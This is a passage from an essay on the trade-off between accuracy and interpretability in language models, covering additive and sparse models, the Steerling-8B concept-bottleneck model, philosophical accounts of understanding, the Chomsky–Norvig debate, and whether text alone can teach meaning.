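The other condition, that simple models come close to complex ones, is harder to meet. The small model from earlier rates the empty text at 0, "not" at −1, "good" at +2 and "not good" at −2. The best additive fit starts at 0.75, adds −2.5 for "not" and adds 0.5 for "good". It misses all four ratings by 0.75, and no additive model can get all four errors below that. A separate term for the pair "not good" would remove the error. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, and nobody could read a model that used more than a tiny fraction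 of them.

Decision trees have a different problem with text. *Explaining text data by bridging interpretable models and LLMs* points out that text data are full of complex interactions and sparse, meaning that any one text contains few of the possible words. A tree five questions deep can check for at most five words in any review, and many reviews will contain none of them.

### What a word-count classifier gives up

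How much accuracy a readable model loses depends on the task. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests on diabetes records, a network similar to the film classifier, which processed each word in isolation, had an F1 score 0.076 lower than the LSTM, which read the words in context. The gap shrank by about 70% when the simple network weighted the words by the LSTM's attention shares.

The gap should be smaller for tasks such as sorting news by topic, where many words point to the same answer. On one set of news articles, the LSTM did almost as well when it gave every word equal attention. This suggests that the evidence was spread widely through each article, though it isn't a test of word counts, because the LSTM still read the words in order.

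A small accuracy gap can also mean that the dataset is too easy. LIME showed that a newsgroup classifier did well partly because of words such as "Posting". A list of such words could match a transformer's accuracy on that dataset and fail on any other.

The label can also depend entirely on word order. In the planted-shortcut test where the order of "#0" and "#1" set the label, the trained networks were almost always right, but a word-count classifier would be right only about half the time, however much data it had.

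In that test, a word-count model must be less accurate because it ignores order, but not all readable models do. A program that checked only which token came first would be easy to understand and perfectly accurate.

These comparisons involve older networks, and a large language model would probably do even better on texts that depend on context. Ximing Wen, a doctoral researcher at Drexel University who works on readable text classifiers, says in AIhub's *Making AI systems more transparent and trustworthy* (2026) that earlier interpretable models always fell behind opaque ones. This is a researcher's summary of the field, not a measurement, but it agrees with Rudin's own account of language.

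### Ways to build a readable language model

Developers have tried several ways to keep a model readable without limiting it to word counts. An additive model replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A curve for "boring" can make the second use of the word in a review count for less than the first. Anyone can draw the curves and read them one at a time, and Rudin and colleagues' credit model works this way with 11 features. A model of this kind still can't represent "not good" if its features are single words.

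A concept bottleneck changes the features instead. A network first estimates how strongly a text expresses each of several named concepts, such as "praise for the acting" or "complaint about the pace", and a weighted sum of these estimates gives the answer. The sum is readable, and it is sensitive to context because the network can use word order to recognise the concepts, but how the network recognises each concept is as hard to follow as before.

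Prototype models compare an input with stored examples. Rudin describes an image model that identifies a bird by matching it to another bird with a similar head. Wen's work applies the idea to text.

Modular networks divide the work among parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward networks. A developer can see which parts were active but not what they did, and each part may be as hard to understand as an ordinary network. Modularity helps more when a developer can replace a part with something readable. Rudin's group did this with a model that predicts breast cancer from mammograms. After finding that it relied on differences between the left and right breasts, they built a simpler version that compares the two sides explicitly. INFORMS reports that the simpler version performed nearly as well, a slightly weaker claim than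 Rudin's statement to Gulan that readable models matched or beat opaque ones in every application she had studied.

### Weight-sparse transformers

The strictest of these designs constrains the whole network. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers that OpenAI trained on Python code with most of their weights set to zero. After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

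The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of the model's parts that could still do the task when every other part was frozen at its average value. When a sparse model and an ordinary one had the same prediction loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections. Removing only the circuit's parts severely damaged performance, so they were necessary for the task.

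One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers could draw all 12 of its nodes and all nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another list, and so how many brackets should close it. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting what a model does on new inputs is much better evidence that we understand it than a plausible label on a neuron.

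*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. It also warns that one weight can belong to several circuits and do something different in each.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Making a model of a given size sparser made it more readable but less capable. Increasing the model's size while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both readability and capability. But the researchers have not been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the strongest ones.

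With the same compute budget, then, the sparse model is less accurate than an ordinary one. A developer could match the ordinary model's accuracy by using more compute, but only at small scales. Reporting that a sparse model "matches" an ordinary one is misleading without giving the difference in compute. Readability takes far less extra compute for models of tabular data. The decision tree for credit took seconds to find, and finding every good tree usually takes only minutes.

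OpenAI's team also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together with translators between their activations, then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark. The ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. If this works more widely, researchers could use sparse models to study accurate models rather than to replace them, but the team calls the results preliminary.

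### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in 2026, applies the concept bottleneck to a model with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical report, describes how an automatic labelling system marked over a trillion tokens of training text with about 33,000 named concepts. Between the transformer and its final scores, the model has a layer that divides the score for each possible next token, y, exactly:

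score(y) = Σ named concepts + Σ unnamed concepts + remainder

The model has about three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. It learns the unnamed concepts during training without labels, and people can try to name them afterwards. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one score.

Guide Labs trained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens of web text, academic papers and code, then on another 150 billion tokens with extra mathematics and code. It compared the model with others of similar size on seven benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, and GSM8K, which contains mathematics word problems. The last column shows the average without GSM8K.

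| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.3 |

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that Steerling scores within about 10% of the other models on average, although they used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The differences in average score range from 3.4 points above LLaMA2 to 15.7 points below OLMo 2. Steerling's lead over the two weakest models comes from GSM8K, where extra training on mathematics and code raised its score from 14.0 to 44.4. Without that benchmark, Steerling has the lowest average in the table. Guide Labs measured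 Steerling's scores itself and took the others from their developers' reports, so the test conditions may differ.

The table can't show how much of the gap is due to readability. Steerling had less training and different data, and it learned by filling in masked words, which most of the others did not. Guide Labs also attributes a fall in Steerling's MMLU score during training to a schedule that masked too much of the text, a mistake unrelated to concepts.

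Guide Labs ran a better test by training small models with and without the concept layer, using the same data and training methods, and comparing how the loss fell as compute increased. The loss fell at least as fast with the layer as without it. The company concludes that readability puts a model at a small disadvantage that stays the same as models get larger. This is the best evidence so far against the claim that readable language models must fall further behind as they grow.

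This evidence isn't conclusive, though. As Guide Labs acknowledges, the concept layer made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, which handicapped them and made later progress look faster than it was. The largest run in the test used about 1/250 of Steerling's compute, and Steerling's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from the small runs. Guide Labs also compares the full-sized model only with other developers' models, not with an otherwise identical model without the concept layer.

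In one of its own experiments, Guide Labs removed the remainder, which made the concepts account for the whole of every score. The model also became much less capable, so the company kept the remainder.

### Named parts and the computation behind them

According to Guide Labs, concepts account for 87.6% of Steerling's scores by size, but that figure includes unnamed concepts. If named concepts contributed 2 to a score, unnamed ones 5 and the remainder 1, the measure would give 7/8, or 87.5%, even though named concepts supplied only a quarter of the total. With the same published figure, their share could also be much larger or smaller.

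A concept's name can also be incomplete. A concept labelled "sports" might carry hidden information about gender, which researchers call concept leakage. Another language model rated how well each named concept matched the words it promotes, averaging 3.77 out of 5.

In *Steerling-8B*, a forum discussion of the model's release, a critic objects that training the concepts to match labels could make the model look readable while its decisions depend on something else. This is not literally true, because the concepts are terms in the sum that produces each score, so changing one changes the score. But ordinary transformer computation, with 8 billion parameters, determines which concepts become active. When someone asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the leading concepts behind part of the answer included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". Those names describe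 the subject of the advice but don't explain how the model arrived at it.

Guide Labs says it doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model. It also found that naming a concept didn't give reliable control over it. In one test, about a third of the concepts stayed inactive however strongly the researchers pushed the model towards them, so they added a training phase to teach it to respond. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024, updated 2026), an essay by the company's chief executive, reports that suppressing selected concepts reduced harmful outputs from 80% to 29%. This is useful to developers even if they can't follow the computation that activates the concepts.

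The sparse transformers let people see much more of the computation, but only on small tasks. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. They accept that complex behaviour in a stronger model would produce enormous circuits, and that some of what such models do may have no simple description. If Cammarata is right that the neurons of ordinary networks are already mostly readable, developers may not need to make networks sparse to get parts they can name, but they would still have to work out how the parts combine.

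### What kind of trade-off is this?

Grote and Buchholz say that two goals genuinely trade off only if it is impossible to achieve both at once and the choice between them is hard because each option is better in some respect. They know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability conflict in this way, though mathematicians have proved that two common measures of fairness are incompatible. A similar proof for accuracy and interpretability would be difficult because interpretability, unlike accuracy, has no exact definition.

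Many philosophers think developers can resolve the trade-off between accuracy and readability only by appealing to moral values, such as whether missing a diagnosis is worse than making one that nobody can account for. Grote and Buchholz reply that when a model's purpose is clear enough, the evidence often settles the choice. For predicting reoffending, a simple model is both accurate and readable. AlphaFold's purpose is to predict the shapes of proteins accurately, and laboratories can then check its predictions, so accuracy matters more than readability. In other cases the conflict may eventually fade if researchers can train a simple model to copy a complex one, though nobody has yet tried this on AlphaFold.

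The argument works best for a model with one job. A chat assistant gives medical information, writes code and drafts complaints, and its developer can't say in advance which goal matters more. Even with only one job, somebody has to define it. A bank will care most about accuracy if it wants to predict defaults, but more about readability if it wants to make decisions its customers can challenge. Choosing between those purposes looks like a value judgement made before the technical work begins.

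The best evidence that readability can be worth its drawbacks comes from Rudin's early work on predicting manhole fires in New York. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression on the records, some of which dated from the 1880s. But engineers could read the simple model, and they noticed mistakes in the data. After the team corrected them, the predictions became more accurate than those of the complex models had been. A comparison on a fixed dataset would not have shown this benefit, because the data can't be corrected.

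But the engineers knew what each variable meant, and experiments with other people have been less encouraging. Grote and Buchholz discuss studies in which participants understood a simple model more easily but made no better decisions and didn't correct its mistakes. They caution that the participants were rarely experts and had never used the model before. Rudin herself accepts opaque models where errors matter little or a person can correct the output, as when a doctor adjusts a computer's outline of an organ.

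### A comparison that could decide the matter

For text classification, researchers could train a word-count model, an additive model with some word pairs, a concept bottleneck and a transformer on the same texts, and give a large language model the same examples. The tasks should include both noisy outcomes, such as loan default, and nearly certain ones, such as an article's topic. Separate scores for texts whose labels depend on word order would show whether a small average gap in accuracy hides a large gap on those texts.

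The fairest test would compare pairs of language models trained with the same data and compute, differing only in the constraint that makes one of them readable. Researchers would repeat each run several times at increasing sizes, up to those people use. In a second set of pairs, they would match the models' accuracy and report how much extra compute the readable one needed. Someone other than the developer should run the benchmarks.

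Researchers would also have to measure how readable both models are, perhaps by planting a rule and testing whether people can find it, or by asking people to predict what happens when the input changes. A constraint that lowers accuracy by two points and doesn't improve anyone's predictions isn't worth having. If the gap in accuracy disappeared as the models grew, that would be strong evidence against the claim that readable models must be worse. A lasting gap could still be due to the particular design, just as the weakness of Breiman's decision trees turned out to come from the method used to find them.

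## From a faithful explanation to understanding

A person can read every step of an accurate model and still not know why the world turns out as the model predicts. "Understanding" can mean a person's grasp of the model, what a person learns about language or the world by using it, or the model's own grasp of language. Each can exist without the others. Anyone who can add can understand the film classifier. It can show them that reviewers who write "boring" tend to give low ratings, but not why. The classifier itself has no grasp of negation, because it ignores the word "not".

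A chat assistant is close to the reverse case, because it handles negation well but nobody can fully explain how. People can also learn about the world from a model they don't understand. A network might pick out a pattern in photographs of moles that doctors then confirm as a sign of melanoma, even though nobody knows how the network detects it.

Philosophers also distinguish between objectual and explanatory understanding. Objectual understanding means knowing a subject and how its parts are connected, even if the connections are only statistical. Explanatory understanding means knowing why something happens. A how-possibly explanation describes how it could happen, while a how-actually explanation describes how it does happen.

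An explanation can help without being exactly true. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares explanations of AI models to scientific models, which usually simplify, and argues that such explanations can give real insight if users know where they simplify. This condition is hard to meet with word scores, because two models with the same scores can respond in opposite ways when someone deletes a word. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic view that a good explanation helps people predict and control a system, whether or not it captures the system's one true algorithm. However, predicting and controlling a classifier is not the same as understanding films or English.

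### A word that predicts praise

Suppose that 1,000 of a classifier's training reviews contain the word "subtitles" and that 800 of those are favourable, compared with half of the reviews overall. If no other word accounts for the difference, the classifier will learn a weight of about +1.4 for "subtitles", since σ(1.4) ≈ 0.80. It is right to use the word, because ignoring it would mean more mistakes on reviews like these. The explanation "'subtitles' raised the score by 1.4" is also perfectly faithful. But the weight fits several accounts of the world:

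- "Subtitles" expresses approval in English.
- Viewers enjoy a film more when they read the dialogue.
- Distributors import only the best foreign films, so most subtitled films are good.

English speakers can rule out that the word expresses approval only because they already know English. A more detailed explanation of the classifier wouldn't show whether reading the dialogue makes a film more enjoyable, but researchers could test this by showing the same film with subtitles to some viewers and dubbed to others.

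Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, turn this into a general argument. They describe a chain of approximations:

f ← h ← g

Here f is the real process, h is the model, and g is the explanation of the model. An accuracy test compares h's predictions with f's outcomes, and a faithfulness test compares g with h. Neither test checks whether h works the way f does, so h could work differently even if the results on both were perfect.

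Wider testing sometimes exposes the problem. Oh and Jin describe networks that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays, partly by using the markers that show left and right. The markers helped because the positive and negative images came from different sources. Saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of an image, faithfully showed this reliance, but they highlighted the markers in the same way as they highlighted cloudy patches in the lungs. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The film classifier would have similar trouble in a country whose distributors import good and bad films alike.

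Wider testing doesn't help if the misleading pattern holds in all the data available for testing. If distributors were equally selective in every country, "subtitles" would predict praise in every collection of reviews. No measure of accuracy could then show whether viewers liked the subtitles or the films.

Even a model that is right for every possible input may not work as the world does. Norvig's *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* contains an example of this, though he uses it to make a different point. When n Supreme Court justices all shake hands with one another, the number of handshakes is n(n − 1)/2. A program could calculate this formula, add up each justice's handshakes with more junior colleagues, or look up the answer in a table for zero to nine justices. All three give 36 for nine justices. A faithful explanation would describe whichever method the program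 used, but the justices use none of these methods when they shake hands.

A researcher could be lucky and have a model that works the way the world does. Oh and Jin reply that she would have the same evidence as an unlucky researcher, an accurate model and a faithful explanation, so her belief would be true but not knowledge. She could instead build the right causal structure into the model. An explanation of the model would then describe the world correctly at the level of detail of that structure, but only because she had assumed it.

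The argument is sound, though partly because Oh and Jin define the chain so narrowly that any experiment on the world counts as outside evidence. Researchers can usually get such evidence, and for language it is often easy to get. They could insert a neutral mention of subtitles into randomly chosen reviews and ask readers how much each reviewer liked the film. If the answers stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the word doesn't express approval. The classifier contributes a hypothesis worth testing. Oh and Jin add that even choosing which hypotheses to test takes some outside knowledge, because the explanation doesn't separate meaningful patterns from accidents of the data.

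### Does it matter that a model is opaque?

If understanding depends mainly on outside evidence, the opacity of large models may matter less than people assume. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main limit on our understanding of the world is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models.

One of her examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which is simple enough to run with coins on a checkerboard. Each coin represents a resident who moves if fewer than 30% of the neighbours are the same type. The board ends up segregated, which shows that mild preferences could produce segregation without institutional racism. Everyone could see how the model worked, but it didn't explain segregation in any real city until later studies gave some limited evidence that such preferences influence where people move.

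Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs, and doctors have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer, so the network can add to their understanding. Another, called Deep Patient, predicts many diseases from medical records, but it partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. The third predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women at telling a gay person from a straight one. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones. Since the opacity is the same, Sullivan concludes that the difference in understanding comes from the evidence connecting each network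 to what it is meant to explain.

Critics reply that link uncertainty and opacity can't be cleanly separated, because finding out that Deep Patient relies on doctors' decisions tells us about the model as well as its link to disease. They also object that Deep Patient shows how it is possible to predict a disease, which is different from showing how the disease could develop. Both objections seem right. Comparing the three networks shows that evidence about the link matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because all three are equally opaque.

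Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan has misidentified what is missing. Machine-learning models are built from data about the world, so they already have an empirical basis that toy models such as Schelling's lack. But researchers don't know the causal mechanism behind the patterns the models have found. This fits the film example, where there is plenty of evidence that "subtitles" goes with high ratings but we don't know why.

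Sullivan gives opacity more weight in a later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022). She argues that when mistakes would have serious consequences, researchers need both stronger outside evidence and a clearer view of the model.

### Chomsky's objection and Norvig's reply

Linguists were arguing about prediction and explanation long before chat assistants existed. At a 2011 MIT symposium, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked the linguist Noam Chomsky about the growing use of statistical learning. According to the transcript in Language Log's *Keynote Panel*, Chomsky replied that the field had adopted a new idea of success, "approximating unanalyzed data". He said that someone who filmed enough swarming bees could predict their next movements better than bee scientists can, but that the scientists wouldn't care because they are trying to do something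 else.

Chomsky accepted some uses of statistics. He described attempts to find word boundaries in continuous speech by looking for points where the next sound is hard to predict. In English, this method finds syllables instead of words, but it works much better with the added rule that each word has one main stress. He said every success he knew of combined statistics with a fact about the structure of language.

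Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, answered that science needs accurate description as well as theory, and that engineering success is evidence, though not proof, that a model is partly right. He also argued that Chomsky's older objections apply only to models that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. Those models can't match a verb to a subject further back, but other probabilistic models can, for example by assigning probabilities to whole sentence structures.

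Chomsky's best-known example, "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", is grammatical even though nobody had said it before, but the same words in reverse order are ungrammatical. He used it to argue that statistics can't capture grammar. Norvig trained a crude statistical model on books published before Chomsky's sentence, and the model assigned the sentence about 10,000 times the probability of its reversal.

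Statistics can also correct a neat theory. Norvig tested the spelling rule "I before E except after C" on a trillion words of text. Following the rule is right 75% of the time, but always writing "ie" is right 79% of the time, because words like "science" and "species" break the rule.

Today's chat assistants leave little doubt that Norvig was right and statistical models can learn much more than Chomsky allowed. But Chomsky's point about explanation still holds. Norvig himself says that a table of four-letter sequences could be far more accurate than the spelling rule without giving any concise insight into how spelling works. He thinks people can still learn from a large model by studying where it fails and how it improves with more data.

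The comparison with bees is also weaker now than it was in 2011. Researchers can change a language model's training text or suppress one of its internal features and see what happens, whereas they can't intervene in a videotape. These experiments can explain the model, but Oh and Jin say that no explanation of the model can show whether people process language in the same way.

### What language models can teach linguists

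Linguists still disagree about how much they can learn from these models. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, describe one camp that considers the models irrelevant to human language, another that wants them to replace existing theories, and a third that treats them as tools for testing theories. Suzuki and Sugawara side with the third camp and try to specify what the models can test.

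Many linguistic theories claim that something is necessary. A famous one holds that children hear too little language to learn complex grammar without strong inborn knowledge of language. A program that learned the same grammar from similar input, without such knowledge built in, would be a counterexample, even if it worked nothing like a child's brain. It would be a how-possibly explanation, like Schelling's model, so it would not show that children learn that way. Suzuki and Sugawara accuse those who want to replace linguistic theory of overlooking this. If the program failed, that would prove even less, because another program might succeed.

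The comparison is fair only if the program gets roughly the input a child gets. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, while large models learn from thousands of times as many. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition, limited developers to 100 million words of training text, and the best models matched much larger ones on tests of grammar and comprehension. But many of the competing models went through the same text hundreds or thousands of times, which no child does.

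Results on difficult grammar are mixed. In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025) conclude that current models offer linguists only "quite limited" help. According to Suzuki and Sugawara, Ziv, Lan and colleagues found that many models did badly on constructions such as the parasitic gap, as in "the book that I filed without reading", and often learned patterns found in no human language more easily than real ones. Johnsen tested models with additional training to follow instructions and found that their judgements mostly reflected hierarchical sentence structure.

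Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, are more optimistic. They object to the common inference that a system trained on strings of words can represent only facts about strings, and point out that children also learn from a stream of sound. They cite an experiment in which networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order. In a later experiment, models trained on the same data with a different objective learned the hierarchical rule that people use. The text alone therefore doesn't determine what a network learns.

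Futrell and Mahowald also dispute the claim that models learn "impossible" languages as easily as real ones. In their study with Kallini and others, every impossible variant they tested was harder for the models to learn than English. This may not contradict Ziv and colleagues' results, since the two studies tested different patterns. Futrell and Mahowald add that a learner can learn an impossible language and still be humanlike. In one experiment, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as well as the real language.

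A model would have to meet a higher standard to show how people process language. Suzuki and Sugawara require it to take in the same kind of input as people, predict a broad range of their behaviour, and have internal stages that correspond to stages in the brain. Some networks for recognising objects come close, because their successive layers predict activity in successive visual areas of the brain. Language models do not come close, since they underestimate how much readers slow down at misleading sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell".

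Activations in language models predict some brain activity in people reading sentences, but so do activations in untrained models. A reanalysis of the brain scans found that simple features such as sentence length and word position could explain much of this predictive success. Researchers also don't know the brain's stages of language processing well enough to say what a good match between a model and the brain would look like.

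So current models can challenge claims about what language learning requires, but they can't yet show how people learn language. Futrell and Mahowald largely agree, since they don't want the models to replace linguistic theory. *Looking forward* (2025), an overview of linguistic theory and methods, suggests that a theory of language might one day include a statistical model, just as the theory of hurricanes includes a statistical model of how weather systems behave.

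### Can text alone teach meaning?

Whether the models themselves understand language is a separate dispute. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language (its observable part, such as marks on a page) can't learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them, so to understand an expression is to recover the intention behind it. Since a collection of texts contains the expressions without the intentions, they conclude that a system can't learn the relation from text alone.

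They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals usually follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It handles small talk well. But when the islander says a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

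In 2020, people could point to language models that failed in much the same way. AI systems proved major open results in mathematics in 2026, so Bender and Koller's argument can no longer rest on weak performance. If they are right, a system can lack meaning in their sense and still solve problems that defeated experts.

High performance doesn't prove that models understand either. A computer can check a formal proof using only the form of its symbols, so a correct proof is poor evidence that the system connects words with things outside language. The proof also doesn't explain how the model found it, though mathematicians can study it to learn why the theorem is true.

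Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models*, they argue that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which a model could learn from text. This is plausible for "justice" or "prime number" but less convincing for "red", because most people would say that someone who had never seen the colour was missing part of the word's meaning.

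Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a word can refer to something because of the word's history. Someone who has only heard the name Peano can still talk about the mathematician, because the name reached them through a chain of speakers that goes back to him. The words in a model's training text have such histories too. If that is enough, the octopus can refer to bears, even though it still couldn't help someone fend one off.

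Another reply is that the argument doesn't apply to the systems people now use. Many models now learn from images as well as text, and developers train them on people's preferences and on problems whose answers a program can check. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from training data that has some connection to meaning. Their conclusion is about learning from form alone, so it doesn't show that today's assistants lack understanding. How much meaning a model can learn from ratings or passed tests is an open question.

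### What evidence inside a model could show

Experiments that change a model's activations could show whether it represents the situation a text describes or only the wording. Suppose that in a story Ann puts a key in a drawer and then moves it to a box. Researchers could look for the activation that represents the key's location and replace it with one from a story in which the key stays in the drawer. If the model represents the situation, the replacement should change its answers to several related questions, such as where the key is and whether someone who opens the box will find it. The same replacement should also work when the story is in French, and a random change of the same size should have less effect.

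The view that the model follows surface patterns would gain support if the replacement only made the word "drawer" more likely, or if the model used unrelated mechanisms for the same fact in different wordings. A failed search would be weaker evidence, because the researchers might have looked in the wrong place. Futrell and Mahowald suggest a more ambitious search for whether models have learned to combine word meanings in the way formal theories of meaning describe. Researchers in the early 2010s tried to build such systems by hand, but couldn't make them work on a large scale.

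Even a clear success wouldn't satisfy everyone, because a network could represent the relations between towns correctly without connecting them to real places, just as an unlabeled map could fit more than one region. Probes can read latitude and longitude from a model's activations, but the connection to real places comes from the researchers, who train the probe on real coordinates. A better test would be to teach a text-only model what a few direction words refer to in a new setting, such as a robot's camera view, and see whether it could work out the others.

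No experiment on a network's internals can settle a dispute about what meaning requires. If a word refers because of its history, two networks with identical weights could differ in what their words refer to, because one learned from human writing and the other got its weights by chance. Someone who thinks meaning consists of relations between concepts would say the two networks understand equally well. Their activations would be the same for every text, so the experiments would give neither side a reason to change its mind.
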